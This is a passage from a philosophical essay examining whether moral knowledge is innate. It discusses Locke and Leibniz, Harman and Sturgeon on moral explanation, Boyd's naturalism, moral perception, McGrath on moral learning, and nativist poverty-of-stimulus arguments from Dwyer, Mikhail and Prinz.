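Locke was not a sceptic about morality, however. He says in the same chapter that moral rules are just as true as logical principles, though less obvious. He thinks they are "capable of demonstration", like the fact that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which is certain even though people need a proof to see it. He also thinks it is our own fault if we fail to learn them. He rejects the idea of an innate law, imprinted on our minds from the start, but accepts a law of nature, which we do not know at first but can discover by using our natural abilities.

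Locke returned to the subject later in the *Essay* (4.3.18). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites this passage as his most famous case of knowledge in which reason is on an equal footing with experience. One of his examples is that where there is no property, there is no injustice. He understands property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right, so he thinks the claim is as certain as any theorem in Euclid. But it is not very informative, because someone could accept it and still deny that anyone owns anything, or that taking a neighbour's grain violates his rights. Locke thought a complete system of demonstrated morality was possible, but he never worked one out.

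Locke's position is a counterexample to the inference from objective morality to inborn knowledge. He held that some moral truths do not depend on human opinion and that people can know them, but he denied that this knowledge is innate. These views are consistent because he thought people could work out moral truths by reasoning. Anyone who wants to infer that moral knowledge is inborn must first show that he was wrong about this.

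Locke thought that the true ground of morality could only be the will and law of God, so a defender of the inference from objective morality to innate moral knowledge might argue that he was not a moral realist in the strict sense. The inference still fails, because someone who thinks that moral truths depend on nobody's will can agree with Locke that people discover them by reasoning and are not born with them.

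### What the senses cannot prove

Leibniz wrote the *New Essays* in 1704 as a dialogue between Philalethes, who presents Locke's opinions, and Theophilus, who presents Leibniz's. It was not published until 1765. Leibniz abandons the argument that Locke had attacked most heavily, that general agreement proves a principle is innate. He thinks agreement is only a sign of innateness. He says that nearly every nation had taken up smoking tobacco in less than a century, and nobody thinks the habit is inborn.

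Leibniz's main argument is that the senses show us particular cases, and no number of cases can prove that something *must* be so. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people they knew of saw day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours, but this doesn't happen near the North Pole. Even where the pattern has never failed, it isn't necessary, because the sun might one day cease to exist. Yet people know that some things must be so, most clearly in arithmetic and geometry. Leibniz concludes that the proofs of such truths must come from within the mind, and he counts some truths of ethics among them.

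Leibniz thinks people need the senses, since someone who had never seen or touched anything would never think of geometry. But he distinguishes what prompts a thought from what proves it. Socrates's drawing prompted the slave boy to see how the areas were related, but measuring the squares on a thousand diagonals would never have proved to him that the area must always double.

The argument applies to morality only if some moral truths are necessary, and at least a few plausibly are. If it is wrong to torture someone for fun, it seems to be wrong in every possible case, not just in the cases people have come across so far. But it follows at most that knowledge of such truths is a priori. Leibniz also calls it innate, because he counts any truth as innate if the mind can derive it from what it already contains.

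Leibniz answers each of Locke's objections. He agrees that people who ask for a reason for a moral rule deserve one, but says that a truth can need proof and still be innate in his sense. He thinks the rule that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us needs clarification as well as proof, because most of us would like more than our share, and it does not follow that we ought to give other people more than theirs. He takes the rule's real meaning to be that we judge more fairly when we look at things from the other person's point of view.

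On remorse, Leibniz says that people constantly act against what they know, for instance by eating and drinking things they know will make them ill. He adds that we would dispute Euclid's proofs too if geometry interfered with our passions and interests as much as morality does. This explains well why individuals do wrong, but it is less convincing about the ancient practice of abandoning infants, because Locke's point was that nobody seemed to think it wrong. Leibniz replies that wickedness sometimes hides what nature has written in our souls. But if he can say this about any custom, no custom could count as evidence against him.

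### Instinct and the natural light

Leibniz thinks that people discover innate truths in two ways. One is the natural light, his term for reason when it sees clearly why something is true. The other is instinct, which leads people to act on a truth without understanding the reason for it, just as they follow the laws of mechanics when they walk without having studied them. He thinks that God gave us moral instincts because morality is too important to wait for us to work out the proofs. His examples include parents' love for their children, affection for other humans, and the impulse to bury the dead.

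Leibniz thinks the most basic moral instinct is to pursue joy and avoid sorrow. Locke had conceded that everyone is born with a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, but he called these inclinations of the appetite and denied that they were truths in the understanding. He added that if people simply followed their appetites, they would overturn all morality. Leibniz replies that an inclination becomes a precept when the understanding puts it into words, and that if the inclination is innate, so is the precept. He grants that nobody knows by reason alone that we should pursue joy, because we know what joy and sorrow are only by feeling them.

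This instinct is for joy in the present, but happiness is lasting joy, so we need reason to consider the future. Someone who instinctively wants another drink at midnight may foresee the hangover if she reasons about it. We can also use reason to derive further conclusions from the principle and to see why an act is right, when by instinct we see only that it is attractive. In *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge*, Markku Roinila, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, quotes a translation in which Leibniz says that we act humanely "by instinct because it pleases us, and by reason because it is right". Roinila thinks that instinct is most useful when we have no time to reason. Someone who meets an animal that seems dangerous does better to run at once, even if she has misjudged the danger.

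It is less clear how certain these moral proofs can be. Leibniz says that moral knowledge is innate in the same way as arithmetic, since both depend on demonstrations, but he thinks that a full proof of some rules of justice must assume that God exists and the soul is immortal. Roinila attributes a more modest view to Leibniz, on which decisions about how to act involve contingent truths, which could have been otherwise and which only God can demonstrate completely. People have to settle for "moral certainty", which Roinila explains as a well-founded presumption that they should replace with knowledge when they can.

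Leibniz's account is weakest where it moves from an inclination to a truth. That everyone seeks joy does not show that they *should* seek it. Leibniz tries to justify the step by saying that every feeling is the perception of a truth, though often a confused perception. But people also feel contempt for strangers and pleasure in revenge. He would blame such feelings on passion or custom, yet he admits that it is harder to tell instincts from customs than to recognise a truth that reason sees clearly. Instinct may lead people in the right direction, but he needs reason to decide which feelings to trust, and he says himself that without reason our instincts could not make morality completely certain.

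### Whether "innate" becomes trivial

Leibniz still has to answer Locke's question about what it means for a truth to be in the mind of someone who has never thought of it. He points out that we know many things we are not thinking about, because they are stored in memory. If acquired knowledge can be in the mind unnoticed, he asks, why can't innate knowledge? The example of memory shows that we can know something without thinking about it now. However, a person who has forgotten a friend's address did once know it, and Locke was asking about truths that nobody has yet learned.

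Leibniz gives a fuller answer by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve a uniform block into Hercules or anything else, and nobody would say that Hercules was already in it. But if the block has veins that mark out the shape of Hercules, then Hercules is in a sense innate in the marble, even though the sculptor must work hard to uncover him. Leibniz thinks that truths are innate in us in this way, as dispositions or tendencies rather than as actual thoughts.

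Leibniz counts only some of what we learn as innate. All of arithmetic is innate in his sense, including the fact that 18 and 19 make 37, even though every child has to learn it. So is the fact that a square is not a circle. The fact that sweet is not bitter is not innate, because we get the ideas of sweet and bitter from our senses, and neither is anything else we know only from observation. Locke's charge that "innate" would cover every truth we learn is therefore mistaken, since Leibniz's use of the word leaves out most of what people know.

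Leibniz's distinction between innate and acquired knowledge matches the one between what people can know a priori and what they can know only from experience. His comparison of the mind to veined marble is meant to add that our minds are shaped to accept some truths more readily than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, Locke could accept that the mind's structure affects what it can learn and still deny that it contains any knowledge or concepts from the start. The veins might be part of our ability to learn. They also don't guarantee truth, and Leibniz relies on proof to show which of our tendencies lead to it.

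In Leibniz's sense, the claim that moral knowledge is innate is not trivial, but it means little more than that people can prove some moral truths by reasoning from what is already in their minds. Locke would have objected mainly to the idea that this reasoning starts from what is already in the mind. He thought that the ideas we reason with come from sensation and from reflecting on the workings of our own minds. Leibniz answered that to reflect is just to attend to what is already within us, and he suspected that he and Locke did not really disagree on this point.

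Someone who argues from objective morality to innate moral knowledge can use "innate" in this broad sense, but then her conclusion is close to what Locke already believed about morality. If she means instead that people have moral knowledge before they reason, Leibniz's proofs don't help her, and she has to explain why the Romans who left their infants to die showed so little sign of it.

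## Whether moral truths can be learned from experience

Locke and Leibniz both looked to reasoning for proofs of moral truths, but people might also learn such truths from experience. The two main objections are the gap David Hume noticed between "is" and "ought", and an argument by Gilbert Harman (not Elizabeth Harman, who wrote about blame) that we do not need moral facts to explain anything we observe.

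### From "is" to "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality would begin with claims about God or human affairs, then switch without explanation from what is to what ought to be. Nothing in nature seems to correspond to an "ought". An essay in Boston Review gives the example of a dropped stone, which has no obligation to fall and does nothing wrong if it doesn't fall as expected.

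Suppose a woman sees a boy take an old man's wallet and sees the old man cry. To deduce that the boy did wrong, she needs another premise, for example that it is wrong to distress people for one's own gain. If she tries to deduce that premise from other things she has seen, she will need yet another moral premise, so she cannot deduce any moral claim from observation alone.

A few philosophers claim to have found exceptions, but Hume's point holds for ordinary cases like this one. However, it only rules out deducing moral claims from observations, and scientists do not deduce their theories from observations either. No collection of fossils logically implies that dinosaurs existed, but palaeontologists believe they did because their existence best explains the fossils. To show that nobody can learn morality from experience, a critic therefore has to show that observations are not even *evidence*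 for moral claims.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005), a set of lecture slides, gives an argument that nobody can find out that any moral claim is true. Its first premise is that moral claims never explain ordinary facts. The second is that an ordinary fact is evidence for a moral claim only if the claim explains it. The third is that inferring moral claims from such evidence is the only way to find out that they are true. A defender of inborn moral knowledge accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because she thinks people have another source of moral knowledge. Her opponents can reject the first premise instead.

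### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Gilbert Harman defended the first premise, with some caution, in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He accepts that people test moral principles against particular cases. Take the principle that we should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. It seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but terribly wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man and sharing out his organs. These tests only compare the principle with our feelings about imagined cases. Harman asks whether we can also test it against the world, as physicists test their theories by experiment.

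Harman accepts that, in one sense, people can see that an act is wrong. Someone who turns a corner and finds children pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight does not have to work out that this is wrong. Her judgement depends on moral ideas she already has, but Harman thinks all observation depends on prior ideas. Even to see that children were burning a cat, she would have to know something about children, cats and fire.

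Harman argues that ethics and science differ in what explains an observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The proton caused the trail, the trail reflected light into his eyes, and his training led him to recognise it. His thought is evidence for his theory because the proton is part of the best explanation of why he had that thought. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence that a proton was there.

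To explain why the onlooker thinks the children are doing wrong, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the cat and her moral outlook, which may come from her upbringing. We do not seem to need to assume also that burning the cat really is wrong. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat because doing so was wrong, in which case the wrongness would help to explain what she saw. He replies that their *belief* that it was wrong would explain their behaviour, whether or not the belief was true.

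Neither numbers nor wrongness can affect our senses, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Physicists never seem to use moral principles in this way, so the comparison with mathematics doesn't help show that moral truths can be learned from experience.

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. He thought we can sometimes have evidence for a hypothesis even if it does not help explain our observations. For example, facts about the average American do not explain anything we observe about a particular American, but we can learn them by studying individuals because they are just facts about individuals taken together. Harman favoured a similar view of morality, on which moral facts are complicated natural facts. His argument therefore most threatens realists who think moral facts are something beyond natural facts.

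### Hitler's depravity

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985). According to a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes (2009), he tests whether a fact is relevant to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. If the fact is irrelevant, everything should have turned out the same. Hitler's moral depravity is relevant by this test, because without it he would not have ordered the extermination of millions of people.

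Sturgeon treats the case of children burning a cat in the same way. On his view, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2022) describes it, the act was wrong because it was gratuitous cruelty. If it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty. The children might have been giving the cat a bath, for example, and we would not have judged that wrong.

A critic may object that this changes too much, and that we should imagine the children doing exactly the same thing to the cat and suppose only that it is not wrong. The onlooker would still have thought it was wrong. Sturgeon agrees, but he points out that this supposition makes our basic moral beliefs wildly mistaken. Peped's *Summary* explains that he treats physics the same way. If the physicist's theories were wildly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton.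 Moral facts and protons therefore either both pass the test or both fail it.

Sturgeon's reply to the charge that ethics has a special problem is a good one, but he has to assume that our moral beliefs are roughly right, for instance that a man who orders mass murder is depraved. Harman can't fairly object to this, because he lets the physicist assume that her theories are roughly right. However, someone who doubts that there are any moral facts will not accept the assumption, and Sturgeon's examples give them little reason to.

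Sturgeon's test is also too easy to pass, because something can pass it without being a cause. If a falling tree's shadow had not moved, the tree would not have fallen and the car beneath it would be undamaged, but the shadow did not crush the car. Hitler's hatred, contempt for human life and appetite for power helped to cause the murders. If his depravity *consisted* in such traits, it helped to cause the murders too. If it was a further, non-natural property that accompanied the traits, it could pass the test as the shadow does, without causing anything. Sturgeon's reply therefore works best for a naturalist.

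The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral realism attributes another reply to Brennan and Sayre-McCord, one that does not depend on naturalism. Many people think that a belief is justified only if it is sensitive to the truth. If someone who thinks this also thinks she is justified in believing that slavery is wrong, she must accept that its wrongness partly explains her belief, so she cannot say that moral facts explain nothing. But the argument does not show how she is sensitive to the wrongness of slavery, and a philosopher who rejects the sensitivity requirement can ignore it.

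### Boyd's comparison with science

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) offers an account of how people acquire moral knowledge, which Sturgeon's examples do not. Richard Boyd starts from important human needs, some physical and others social or psychological, such as the needs for friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. He thinks the things that satisfy these needs tend to occur together. In moderation they support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and education help sustain them. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic cluster, by analogy with the processes that keep a living body stable. He proposes that moral goodness just is this cluster and whatever holds it together. An act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes them.

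Health is a similar property. It involves many things that usually go together and has borderline cases, and doctors had to discover much of what belongs to it. Boyd thinks that people learn about goodness in the same way. He says that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science, and he includes observing our own feelings and using sympathy to understand other people's. He also thinks history provides experiments. Nobody could have known how democracy supports other human goods before democracies existed, and he thinks that people needed the lessons of the first ones to see how deeply wrong slavery was.

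People interpret these observations using moral beliefs they already hold, just as scientists rely on existing theories. The method works if the starting beliefs are close enough to the truth in the right respects. Seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything, but they believed correctly that the properties of a substance depend on tiny particles, and this was enough to put chemistry on the right track. Boyd thinks we had a better starting point in morality, because it is no accident that human beings can recognise many of their own and other people's needs. He agrees with Locke that nature has fitted us for moral knowledge, by which he means that we have an inborn ability to recognise needs, not a stock of inborn moral beliefs.

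An obvious objection is that moral beliefs often reflect the interests of the powerful. The doctrine that kings rule by divine right served kings and aristocrats rather than human needs in general. Boyd replies that the doctrine would have been useless to them unless talk about rights was usually connected in some way to what ordinary people needed. That is plausible, but the connection may be strong enough to make propaganda effective and still too weak to correct a society's mistakes.

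Boyd's account also depends on the claim that goodness is this cluster of human goods. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no such claim could be true as a definition, because we can always sensibly ask whether something with the natural property is really good. Many naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Horgan and Timmons among critics who think the thought experiments supporting this claim about "water" do not work for "good". Boyd calls his proposal a controversial hypothesis and says he wants only to show that moral realism is plausible.

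Hume's gap remains on Boyd's view. A study might show that free schooling improves people's health and friendships, but unless Boyd is right about what goodness is, this isn't evidence that free schooling is good. He could reply that temperature readings, too, are evidence about the motion of molecules only if physicists are right about what heat is. The survey *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes such accounts as holding that people use reason to infer moral truths from experience. If Boyd is right, moral knowledge comes from experience and reason together, a possibility that the argument for innate knowledge has to rule out.

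### Seeing that an act is cruel

Some philosophers think people can sometimes perceive moral facts rather than infer them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives the example of someone who comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for entertainment and immediately believes this is wrong. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) holds that people often perceive wrongs, though he points out that someone can see a wrong act without seeing its wrongness, just as someone can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. If we have just watched a man receive change for a hundred-dollar bill, and he then tells a friend who needs a small loan that he has no cash, Audi thinks we may hear both the lie and its wrongness.

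We can see that a man is angry from his lowered brows and tight jaw, usually without reasoning about them. Perhaps we can see cruelty in the same way when he smiles as he twists a child's arm. The philosopher Preston Werner says in an interview with the Prindle Institute that people can literally see and hear badness, because their emotions affect how they process what they perceive. Since anger has no single look and we can still see it, the common objection that badness doesn't look like anything is weaker than it seems.

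A more serious difficulty is that anger *causes* the scowl by which we recognise it. By contrast, according to an objection reported in the thesis by Gonzalez Arias, moral properties affect nothing, and we can perceive only what affects us causally. The objection does not apply to part of cruelty, because a man's pleasure in a child's pain does help to cause what we see. But "cruel" both describes an act and condemns it. Philosophers call such terms "thick" and terms such as "wrong" "thin". Someone could agree that a punishment is cruel in the descriptive sense and still wonder whether it is wrong. *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014) notes that even if we do perceive thick properties, we could build all moral knowledge on perception only if knowledge of thin properties rested on them. The paper expresses strong doubt that it does.

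Critics also suspect that what seems to be moral perception comes from the perceiver's existing moral beliefs. The young raider who killed a man for his village's grain saw the same events as the villagers, and his eyes were as good as theirs, but they may have seen a murder where he saw a brave deed. If the difference came from the moral beliefs each side already held, then what the villagers saw is no better supported than those beliefs.

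Defenders of moral perception can point out that a physicist also relies on his beliefs when he sees a proton in a vapour trail. Trained perception can still give us knowledge. But physicists can support their theories with other observations. If the villagers can support their moral beliefs only with further moral perceptions, which depend on those same beliefs, the raider can claim the same support for his.

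*A Christian Philosophy* gives the example of an arm cut off in self-defence. The example is a problem only for someone who arrives late, because a person who watched from the start could see who attacked whom. It is harder to explain how she knows that who attacked whom matters morally, since she does not obviously learn that by seeing the attack.

*What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (Hutton 2023) discusses a more modest claim by Jonna Vance and Werner. They argue that our attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant features of a scene. A traveller in a noisy station, for instance, might notice a lost child before the advertisements. This could help her learn what she needs to know to judge well, even if she never perceives rightness or wrongness.

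### McGrath on neighbours, parents and reformers

Mackie complained that moral knowledge would require a special faculty. In *Moral knowledge by perception*, Sarah McGrath (2004) replied that if we have moral knowledge, we get at least some of it by perception. Her book *Moral Knowledge* (2019) extends this idea with the working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same things can stop them acquiring or keeping it. She concentrates on areas where the hypothesis seems least likely to be true, as she explains in a summary of the book (McGrath 2023), and does not try to prove it outright.

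Testimony is one possible source of moral knowledge. McGrath thinks that children naturally adopt the moral beliefs of the people around them, and that a child who does so can have full moral knowledge. The people she learns from must have that knowledge themselves and be reliable, and she must have no reason to distrust them. She doesn't have to be able to explain why the belief is true, just as she can know from a teacher that whales are mammals without being able to defend it.

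McGrath thinks it can be reasonable for adults to defer to others on moral questions too, although this has two drawbacks. Someone who believes that a practice is wrong only because a friend told her so usually cannot explain why it is wrong, and she cannot avoid it for the reasons that make it wrong. It is also hard to tell whom to trust, because we can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we mostly judge other people's moral sense by how far they agree with us.

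In a review of McGrath's book, Ceri (2023) asks how we are supposed to recognise a reliable moral source, and whether there are any. She also objects that McGrath takes for granted that moral knowledge exists. This objection is fair, but defenders of innate moral knowledge can't use it because their own argument starts from the same assumption. They can still object that testimony doesn't explain how the first teacher came to know moral truths.

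For that reason, McGrath's claims about observation matter more here. She thinks experience helps people acquire moral concepts, prompts moral beliefs they would not otherwise have formed, and trains their judgement until it is reliable enough to give them knowledge. Most controversially, she thinks it can confirm or disconfirm even the most basic moral claims. In her main example, Ted believes that same-sex relationships are wrong, then discovers that his colleague Fred, whom he regards as a good person, is in one. Ted could think less of Fred, but it may be more reasonable for him to become less sure that such relationships are wrong.

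Phillips (2020) finds this persuasive but thinks it proves less than it may appear to. The discovery counts against Ted's belief only because he also believes that Fred is a good person who would not regularly do something seriously wrong, which is itself partly a moral belief. Someone who thinks people know the basic moral truths a priori can therefore accept the example. McGrath claims only that people can also learn these truths from experience, and she does not deny that they can know them a priori.

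Wilkinson (2021) argues that the example is really one of testimony. Fred's conduct shows Ted that Fred thinks the relationship is permissible, and Ted has reason to trust his judgement. Wilkinson adds that testimony can transmit any kind of knowledge, including logical truths that nobody could discover by observation, so learning a truth from other people does not show that anyone observed it. This objection might not apply if Fred had never thought about the question and just had a habit of avoiding what is wrong. But Ted would still need to know something about right and wrong to recognise that habit.

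Evidence of this kind can also mislead people who are right. Imagine a woman who has realised that slavery is wrong, but whose otherwise kind and honest neighbours own slaves. On McGrath's view, their behaviour gives her some reason to doubt herself, and she might lose her knowledge as a result. Hilary Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, notes that McGrath raises this problem for moral reformers but does not explain how they can be justified in continuing to disagree with the majority.

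Kornblith's main criticism is that McGrath's examples start with people who already have plenty of moral knowledge. He imagines someone serving a pie who gives everyone else equal slices and himself a much larger one. The other diners see at once that this is unfair. They might have learned to see it through their general abilities, or they might have an inborn capacity for detecting unfairness. Kornblith thinks McGrath's arguments do not favour either explanation. An inborn capacity could give people moral knowledge even if they were born with none. McGrath herself calls innate moral knowledge a live possibility in a footnote that Kornblith quotes.

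### Which moral facts experience could not reach

Whether people can learn moral truths from experience depends largely on what moral facts are. If Boyd is right, people can study goodness much as they study health, and their lack of a special organ for detecting goodness is no more mysterious than their lack of one for detecting health. They might still have inborn moral beliefs, but nobody could infer this from the objectivity of morality.

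Harman's argument has full force only if moral facts are non-natural and cause nothing. In that case, the wrongness of burning the cat has no effect on what anyone sees. People can still learn from experience that cats feel pain, and someone who already knows some moral truths can use experience to learn others, as Ted does. But it seems that the first person to think about the matter could not have learned from experience that pain counts against an act. The claim that moral knowledge cannot come from experience is therefore plausible at most for basic truths about non-natural moral facts.

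Facts about God's will are not obviously beyond the reach of experience, because a God who acts in the world could reveal his will through what people see and hear. To rule out experience as a source of moral knowledge, A Christian Philosophy has to start from non-natural realism, which is more specific and more controversial than the claim that morality is objective. It then has to explain how facts that cannot affect our eyes could have influenced the beliefs we were born with.

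## Whether children acquire morality by an innate capacity

Kornblith left open whether the diners in his pie example had learned to see unfairness or were born able to. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to settle such questions by studying what children know, what adults teach them, and how infants respond before anyone has taught them much. Moral nativism is the view that people have inborn mental capacities specific to morality. Its opponents agree that children are born able to learn, feel and reason, but think these general abilities are enough for them to acquire morality.

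### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for moral nativism is that children know more about morality than they could have learned from the evidence around them. It is modeled on Chomsky's argument about grammar. Philosophers call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where "stimulus" means that evidence.

In 1999 the philosopher Susan Dwyer argued that children have an innate capacity to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if she did. As Prinz reports the argument, children begin to treat the two kinds of rule differently between the ages of two and three. Their parents don't explain the difference, and they punish children for breaking rules of both kinds. Parenting also varies widely around the world, yet all children seem to end up drawing the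 distinction.

The legal scholar John Mikhail relies on a subtler distinction, which philosophers usually illustrate with trolley cases. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes the two standard ones. In the first, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people think it is permissible to pull the switch but not to push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

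Mikhail explains these judgements by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect of pursuing that result. The man on the footbridge saves the five by being in the trolley's way, so harming him is the means. The five would survive even if the person on the sidetrack jumped clear, so harming him is a side effect. To judge in line with the doctrine, people have to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery (in law, unlawful physical contact). Yet few people could state the doctrine, and hardly any parents teach it.

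The lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* break arguments of this kind into six steps. Applied to Mikhail's example, they are:

1. Children come to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect.
2. To learn this from the evidence alone, they would need particular evidence, such as an explanation or examples that rule out the alternatives.
3. They do not get this evidence.
4. So they do not learn the distinction from the evidence alone.
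5. Whatever children do not learn from the evidence alone, they acquire with the help of inborn equipment that steers their learning.
6. So they acquire this distinction with the help of such equipment.

Nativists call the equipment a universal moral grammar. They think that its inborn principles help children acquire the moral code of their own society.

Mikhail thinks his critics underestimate how much children have to learn. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he says that parents could easily teach simple commands such as "share your toys", but that even young children's moral competence resembles a well-developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. He argues that neither instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation explains this, and concludes that the knowledge may be innate. He is right to say only "may", because children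 could still learn it in a way nobody has yet explained. This kind of argument has a mixed record even in linguistics. *Origins of Moral Psychology* quotes a 2002 review by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz that found no good example in that field, and its author knows of only one since.

The trolley cases also differ in more than one way. Pushing a man off a bridge requires touching him, and people may simply recoil from that. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives a pair of cases that don't differ in physical contact. One pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion. Another sets off the fire alarm, foreseeing that the classmate will cry. If children think the first pupil behaved worse, physical contact cannot be the reason.

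### What adults show children without saying it

Prinz thinks Dwyer has offered the right kind of argument for a nativist, but he denies that the evidence available to children is poor. Parents tend to respond to a child who hurts someone by asserting their power and talking about rights. When a child breaks a convention, they are more likely to reason with her and appeal to social order. Researchers have observed this in parents of three-year-olds, and there is evidence of similar differences in Japan and India. Prinz also watched four children aged about eighteen months at a party. None showed remorse after hurting another child, but their parents scolded them, made them sit in the corner and told them to say sorry. The parents never got angry about bad manners.

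Children can also learn from how other children react. A boy who wears pyjamas to school will probably get laughed at, while a boy who starts fights will make enemies. Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that adults can pass on their morality without meaning to, because they "leak" it through their emotional reactions and choice of words. If she is right, nativists can't show that children get too little evidence to learn morality just by showing that parents rarely explain the rules.

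Dwyer could reply that no child has been punished for every kind of wrong. A girl may learn from experience that she shouldn't bully people, but not that she shouldn't embezzle money or murder anyone with an axe. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this to new cases. He challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children make without having been taught enough to make it, and says he knows of none. Mikhail's distinction is an obvious candidate, since "don't harm others" counts equally against pulling the switch and pushing the man.

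The most direct test would be to raise a child without any moral guidance, but that would be cruel. The closest case is that of Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently having grown up there alone. A young doctor, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, took him in and later tested whether he had a sense of justice. After Victor had worked well for two hours and was expecting praise, Itard threw his books around the room and dragged him towards the closet where he had once been confined. Victor had always submitted to punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and took this as proof that Victor could feel injustice.

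Prinz isn't convinced. Itard had long been punishing Victor for stealing, so Victor might have acquired a sense of justice from him. Or Victor might have had no such sense and been furious at being attacked when he expected a reward. Rats can react violently to a similar disappointment.

### Whether any moral rule is universal

If any moral rules are inborn and fixed, they should exist in every society. A ban on harming people, or at least innocent people, seems the most promising example, but Prinz calls the evidence for a universal ban "depressingly weak". Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had cut off the head of an innocent person from another village, and the women cheered him when he came home. In some groups in highland New Guinea, killings made up 20% to 35% of recorded male deaths.

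Every society forbids some kinds of harm, but Prinz thinks that all they share is the platitude "Harm when and only when the pros outweigh the cons," which could be said of any action. He thinks a rule against harming others without an overriding reason is also empty unless someone can give a principled list of such reasons, because societies have allowed people to harm one another for punishment, beauty, conquest and fun.

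This second objection is too strong. If people everywhere expect a justification for wounding a neighbour but not for humming a tune, they share a belief about harm, even if they disagree about which reasons are good enough. Prinz has better evidence in cases where people seem to expect no justification. For instance, he cites a report that the Gahuku Gama of Papua New Guinea did not think it immoral to harm people outside their own social group.

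Even a rule found in every society might be learned, just as people everywhere learn that water quenches thirst. People rarely gain anything by punching their neighbours, and a society that allowed it would be unstable, so every society has good reason to invent rules against it.

Prinz treats sharing in the same way. Anthropologists asked people in fifteen small-scale societies to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Western players typically offer about 45%. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Prinz suggests that they expect less from one another because they live off small family farms and seldom depend on people outside the family. But players in every society offered far more than 1%. The results count against an inborn rule that fixes a fair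 share, but are compatible with an inborn tendency to share that each society adjusts.

Even an inborn aversion need not be moral. People avoid rotten meat because it disgusts them, but they don't blame someone who eats it. Prinz thinks people may have a similar inborn aversion to incest. It becomes a moral rule only when a society punishes incest and teaches people to be ashamed of it. One study of a large and varied sample of cultures found that only 44% had a taboo against incest within the immediate family.

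Prinz proposes instead that morality grows out of abilities that are not themselves moral. Parents punish a child or withdraw their affection when she misbehaves, so she comes to feel bad about misbehaving, which is the beginning of guilt. Because she can imagine being in someone else's place, she gets angry when she sees a stranger mistreated. She can also have feelings about her feelings, such as guilt at not being sorry. Prinz compares morality to religion, which also appears in every society and which, he says, most researchers regard as a by-product of other abilities.

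Prinz admits this account is sketchy and speculative, and he claims only that the case for nativism is incomplete. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, reach a conclusion between his and Mikhail's. They find little evidence that moral judgement works like Chomsky's grammar, with fixed principles and a few settings, but they think children learn moral rules so easily that their brains must be prepared for it in some way. Prinz's account explains why a child feels bad about hurting people, but not how she comes to treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect.

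### Learning a rule from three examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, try to fill this gap with a principle from research on how children learn words. Lopez, a co-author, describes an experiment with three- and four-year-olds. When the children heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian, they took it to mean dogs in general, but when they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. According to this "size principle", when two hypotheses fit the evidence and one covers only some of the other's cases, the evidence favours the smaller one.

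Rules can be narrow or broad too. Suppose a girl is trying to work out her parents' rule about paint on the carpet. Twelve types of behaviour would leave paint there. In four of them she puts it there herself, for example by flicking a brush. In the other eight she lets it happen, for example by not stopping her little brother. A narrow rule would forbid only the four, and a broad rule would forbid all twelve. She has seen her parents object three times, each time to someone putting paint on the carpet.

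Both rules fit the three examples the girl has seen, but the narrow rule makes them 27 times as likely. If each example is a random choice from everything the rule forbids, the chance of any particular example is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one. The chance of these three is therefore (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the broad one. If she began by thinking the two rules equally probable, she should now give the narrow rule a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

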